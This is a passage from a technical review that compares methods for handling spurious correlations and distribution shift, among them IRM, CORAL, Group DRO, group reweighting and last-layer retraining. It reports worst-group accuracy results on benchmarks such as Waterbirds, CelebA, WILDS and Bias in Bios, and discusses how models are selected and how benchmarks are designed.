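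Some of the differences are also uncertain. For tumour detection, standard deviations over ten runs were between 6 and 8 points. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but IRM's deficit of 6.1 points could be. CORAL's one success, a gain of 1.8 points on camera traps, comes from only three runs. CORAL also scored lower than ERM on new pictures from the training cameras (43.5 against 47.0), so it narrowed the gap between familiar and new cameras partly by doing worse on the familiar ones.

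These scores come from the benchmark's first years and from networks such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT. They are useful for comparing the methods under one protocol, but they are weak evidence of what newer models can achieve on the same tasks.

### Balancing compared with penalties

Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing against Group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. For CivilComments, they defined groups by the label and whether a comment mentions *any* of the eight identities. Balancing these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for balancing classes and 61.3% for ERM. This broader attribute improved on class weights, whereas Koh and colleagues' narrower one did not, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and tuning.

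Idrissi and colleagues suggest that simple balancing did worse than Group DRO on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is too mild to warrant such a strong correction. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, but balancing all six groups gives those pairs half the weight. Group DRO can use a less extreme weighting. This explanation is a conjecture, which they illustrate with one hand-picked sentence.

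The worst-group accuracy of ERM, the usual baseline, varies widely between papers. With extensive tuning, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% in the standard runs by Sagawa and colleagues. These differences of 25.5 and 38.6 points are larger than many of the gains reported for new methods, so a score from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

Yang and colleagues tuned penalty methods and reweighting methods the same way in their benchmark of subpopulation shift. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy and ran it with three seeds. Besides IRM, they tested a feature-matching penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table shows worst-group accuracy when attribute labels are available for both training and validation.

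| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| IRM | 74.5% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| MMD penalty | 83.9% | 24.4% | 54.5% | 69.1% |
| Group weights | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% |

Group weights beat IRM on all four datasets, by 5 to 27 points. The MMD penalty was less consistent, gaining almost 15 points over ERM on Waterbirds but losing 38 on CelebA, where the model predicted "blond" less often. Its average accuracy on CelebA was still 92.5%, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 93.4% to 74.3%.

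Unequal class proportions may explain part of the CelebA result. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a penalty that matches features between the sexes would discourage a feature for blond hair. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty helped on Waterbirds, where the proportions differ even more (2% of the birds on land backgrounds and 85% of those on water backgrounds are waterbirds).

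These experiments compare penalties with weights but don't combine the two. A penalty that performs worse than group weights could still improve a model already trained with them, as in the causal-balancing experiments, where CORAL helped on the coloured digits.

### Whether the representation needs to change

Last-layer retraining had the highest scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, although it leaves the ERM representation unchanged. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the representation and of the classifier separately. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over datasets with the same main type of shift.

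| Main type of shift | Balanced representation | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

On datasets with spurious correlations, ERM's features seem to contain enough information about the label, but the final classifier gives too much weight to the spurious ones. IRM and CORAL usually try to change the features, which is harder and may be unnecessary on these datasets. The experiment balanced the data used to train the representation but did not penalise its features, so it is only indirect evidence about IRM and CORAL penalties.

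Retraining the last layer can lower worst-group accuracy. On NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes photographed in different contexts, worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% with ERM to 23.7% with last-layer retraining. Some combinations of class and context have no training images, so the groups cannot be balanced exactly.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also make a model's positive predictions less reliable. On CelebA, group weights raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points, but precision (the share of a class's predictions that are correct) fell from 76% to 63% for the less precise class. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 50% to 76%, while precision for the less precise class fell from 38% to 28%. A clinic that follows up every positive result might not accept that loss of precision.

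### Choosing models without attribute labels

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to choose a stopping point without attribute labels. Compared with the best possible choice for each model, stopping at the highest *worst-class* validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over six datasets, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. This is encouraging because every validation example already has a class label.

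The criterion works best when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would fail on the coloured digits, where a rule based on colour is more accurate in both classes of the training data than one based on the digit.

Attribute labels do not solve the problem if the rare group is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this situation in 2026, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets. It found that the shortage of rare examples made model selection unreliable. If the rarest group has ten validation images and a model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large for choosing between most values of λ.

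In that study, methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images so that the model's decision changes and adds them to the training data, was the most consistent. Several of the other methods needed group labels, and an automatic tool for finding the groups performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The study did not include IRM or CORAL, but tuning either on worst-group accuracy would be limited by the same shortage of validation examples.

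### When feature matching helps

In a recent experiment, CORAL's results depended strongly on the kind of shift. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared CORAL with other methods that use labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and tuned every method on ten labelled target images per class.

The first tests used digit images from MNIST, house numbers in street photographs (SVHN), and postal envelopes (USPS). The images look different in each collection, but a given shape means the same digit in all of them. The unlabelled target samples contained equal numbers of each digit.

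| Source and target | ERM | CORAL, 100 target images per digit | CORAL, 10 target images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.6% | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4% | 75.9% | 64.7% |

With 100 images per digit, CORAL gained between 15 and 27 points. Its gains were smaller with ten per digit, as we would expect from noisier estimates of the target covariances.

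Kim and colleagues ran their second set of tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of Colored MNIST. Three groups formed the source and the remaining minority group was the target. In Waterbirds, for example, a model had to classify waterbirds on land after seeing labels only for the other combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
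| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| MMD penalty | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| Group DRO, source groups only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Group DRO with labelled target images | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

CORAL was within 4 points of ERM on all three datasets. Kim and colleagues point out that matching overall distributions often aligns the background, sex or colour instead of the useful features. Differing class proportions are also a problem. In Waterbirds, 22% of the source images show waterbirds, but all of the target images do. As with the tumour data, exact matching would therefore make the two error rates sum to at least 78 percentage points. For CelebA, the minimum is 86 points.

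This makes the second test unusually hard for CORAL, and it does not represent a hospital network where every site has both healthy and ill patients. With labels for the missing group, Group DRO gained 26 to 70 points over its source-only version (last row).

Kim and colleagues' own method scored 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, much better than CORAL. It trains on predictions from several source classifiers and optimises for their worst-case mixture, without matching feature distributions. But it reached only 7.5% on Colored MNIST, where none of the methods without labelled target images learned to ignore colour.

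### Where IRM did well

The most favourable recent results for IRM come from Grunenwald and colleagues, who tested it on text. They asked whether a review of a book was helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. For each task, they created a spurious correlation in three ways:

1. **From the label.** They inserted a word linked to one class before common words such as "the" and "of". It agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.
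2. **From a hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced the label, and a noisy copy of that variable determined the inserted word. The copy was wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
3. **From selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose the examples so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of them.

They then reversed the correlation completely for testing. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy of ERM followed by that of IRM.

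| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine settings. It often started discarding the misleading feature even when the correlation differed only slightly between the two environments, and accuracy tended to rise as that difference grew. When the correlation was the same in both environments, IRM behaved like ERM. When Grunenwald and colleagues added more label noise, ERM relied increasingly on the misleading feature, while IRM's accuracy changed little.

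A further experiment used the naturally occurring correlation between profession and gender in *Bias in Bios*, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with both. Grunenwald and colleagues formed ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female. In one training environment, 99% of the people in each profession had its typical gender, and in the other, 80% did. The test data reversed this link. Average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM.

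IRM raised accuracy more for the five pairs of similar professions (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five pairs of dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%). When the text makes it hard to tell two professions apart, a model is more likely to rely on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three seeds.

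The last experiment added actors' names to film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones, and a language model may already associate both names with certain kinds of film. Overall accuracy on the test reviews was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRM with λ = 10 and 70.4% with λ = 100. The average hides a larger change:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
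|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name conflicts with the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The stronger penalty gained almost 10 points where the name was misleading, but lost 4 points on ordinary reviews and 14 where the name was helpful. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each kind of review will occur.

### How far the text results extend

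These experiments favoured IRM because the classifier had little room to memorise its training data. It was linear, used only 768 features and had at least 70,000 training examples in the nine main settings, so a two-class model had about 90 or more examples per learned weight. Grunenwald and colleagues note that their results may not hold for a fully fine-tuned model.

They also constructed the environments to differ mainly in the strength of the spurious correlation, which is rare in natural sources of data. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov in which IRM had limited benefits when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. The results on CivilComments show a similar contrast. Koh and colleagues saw no clear benefit from IRM, but they cite a 2020 experiment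 by Adragna and colleagues in which IRM helped minority groups in a simplified version of the data with artificial environments.

The most important omission for practical use is a comparison with group weights. Grunenwald and colleagues needed to know each person's gender to create the two environments for the biographies. With the same labels, they could have balanced profession and gender in the training data and then trained normally. IRM doesn't need such labels when suitable environments already exist, which is its practical advantage, but this experiment did not test that case. The results therefore show that the penalty can remove a shortcut, but not that it does so better than group weights.

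### Whether benchmarks test the right thing

IRM may also do poorly on many benchmarks because using the spurious feature does not lower the test score, so a model gains nothing by ignoring it. In the coloured-digit test images, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. If it agreed 85% of the time, a rule based on colour would be right 85% of the time and a rule based on the digit 75%, so the colour rule would score higher.

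The training environments also affect the results. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three in Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the median when colour usually agreed with the label in the new environment, but the gap was much smaller when that relationship was mostly reversed.

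The difference comes from how often colour predicts the label in the pooled training data. In both versions, the test environment has 10% agreement. If the three training environments have 90%, 80% and 70% agreement, colour is right for 80% of the pooled images, more often than the digit. If the third has 20% agreement instead, colour is right for only 63%, so even ERM should learn to rely mainly on the digit. The second version of the benchmark is therefore much easier, and a good score on it is weaker evidence that a penalty works.

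WILDS doesn't use artificial colours, but its tasks were not designed to isolate spurious features. Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy drops substantially between the training and test distributions, which can happen for several reasons. In the land-use task, accuracy is lowest in Africa, where the mix of building types differs greatly from other regions. In images from new cameras, the mix of species changes as well as the background. A model that ignored every spurious feature could still lose accuracy in both cases.

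One way to look for harmful shortcuts is to check whether better performance on familiar data comes with worse performance on new data. Tumour detection shows some sign of this. Tuning ERM on the training hospitals instead of a separate one raised accuracy on the training hospitals from 93.2% to 98.7% but lowered it at the test hospital. The drop at the test hospital is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence is weak.

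Idrissi and colleagues balanced Waterbirds by discarding all but 224 of its 4,795 training images and still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, about the same as Group DRO on the full dataset. They ask whether benchmarks with known spurious features are too easy or whether reweighting methods make poor use of the additional data. A pretrained network probably already has good features for birds, which leaves little for a penalty on the representation to improve.

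A reference model without access to the spurious feature helps distinguish these explanations. On Colored MNIST, the greyscale model was far more accurate than ERM on reversed colours, so a penalty had room to improve on ERM. If a similar reference model scored no higher than ERM on another benchmark, a failure of IRM or CORAL there would be weak evidence that they cannot remove shortcuts.
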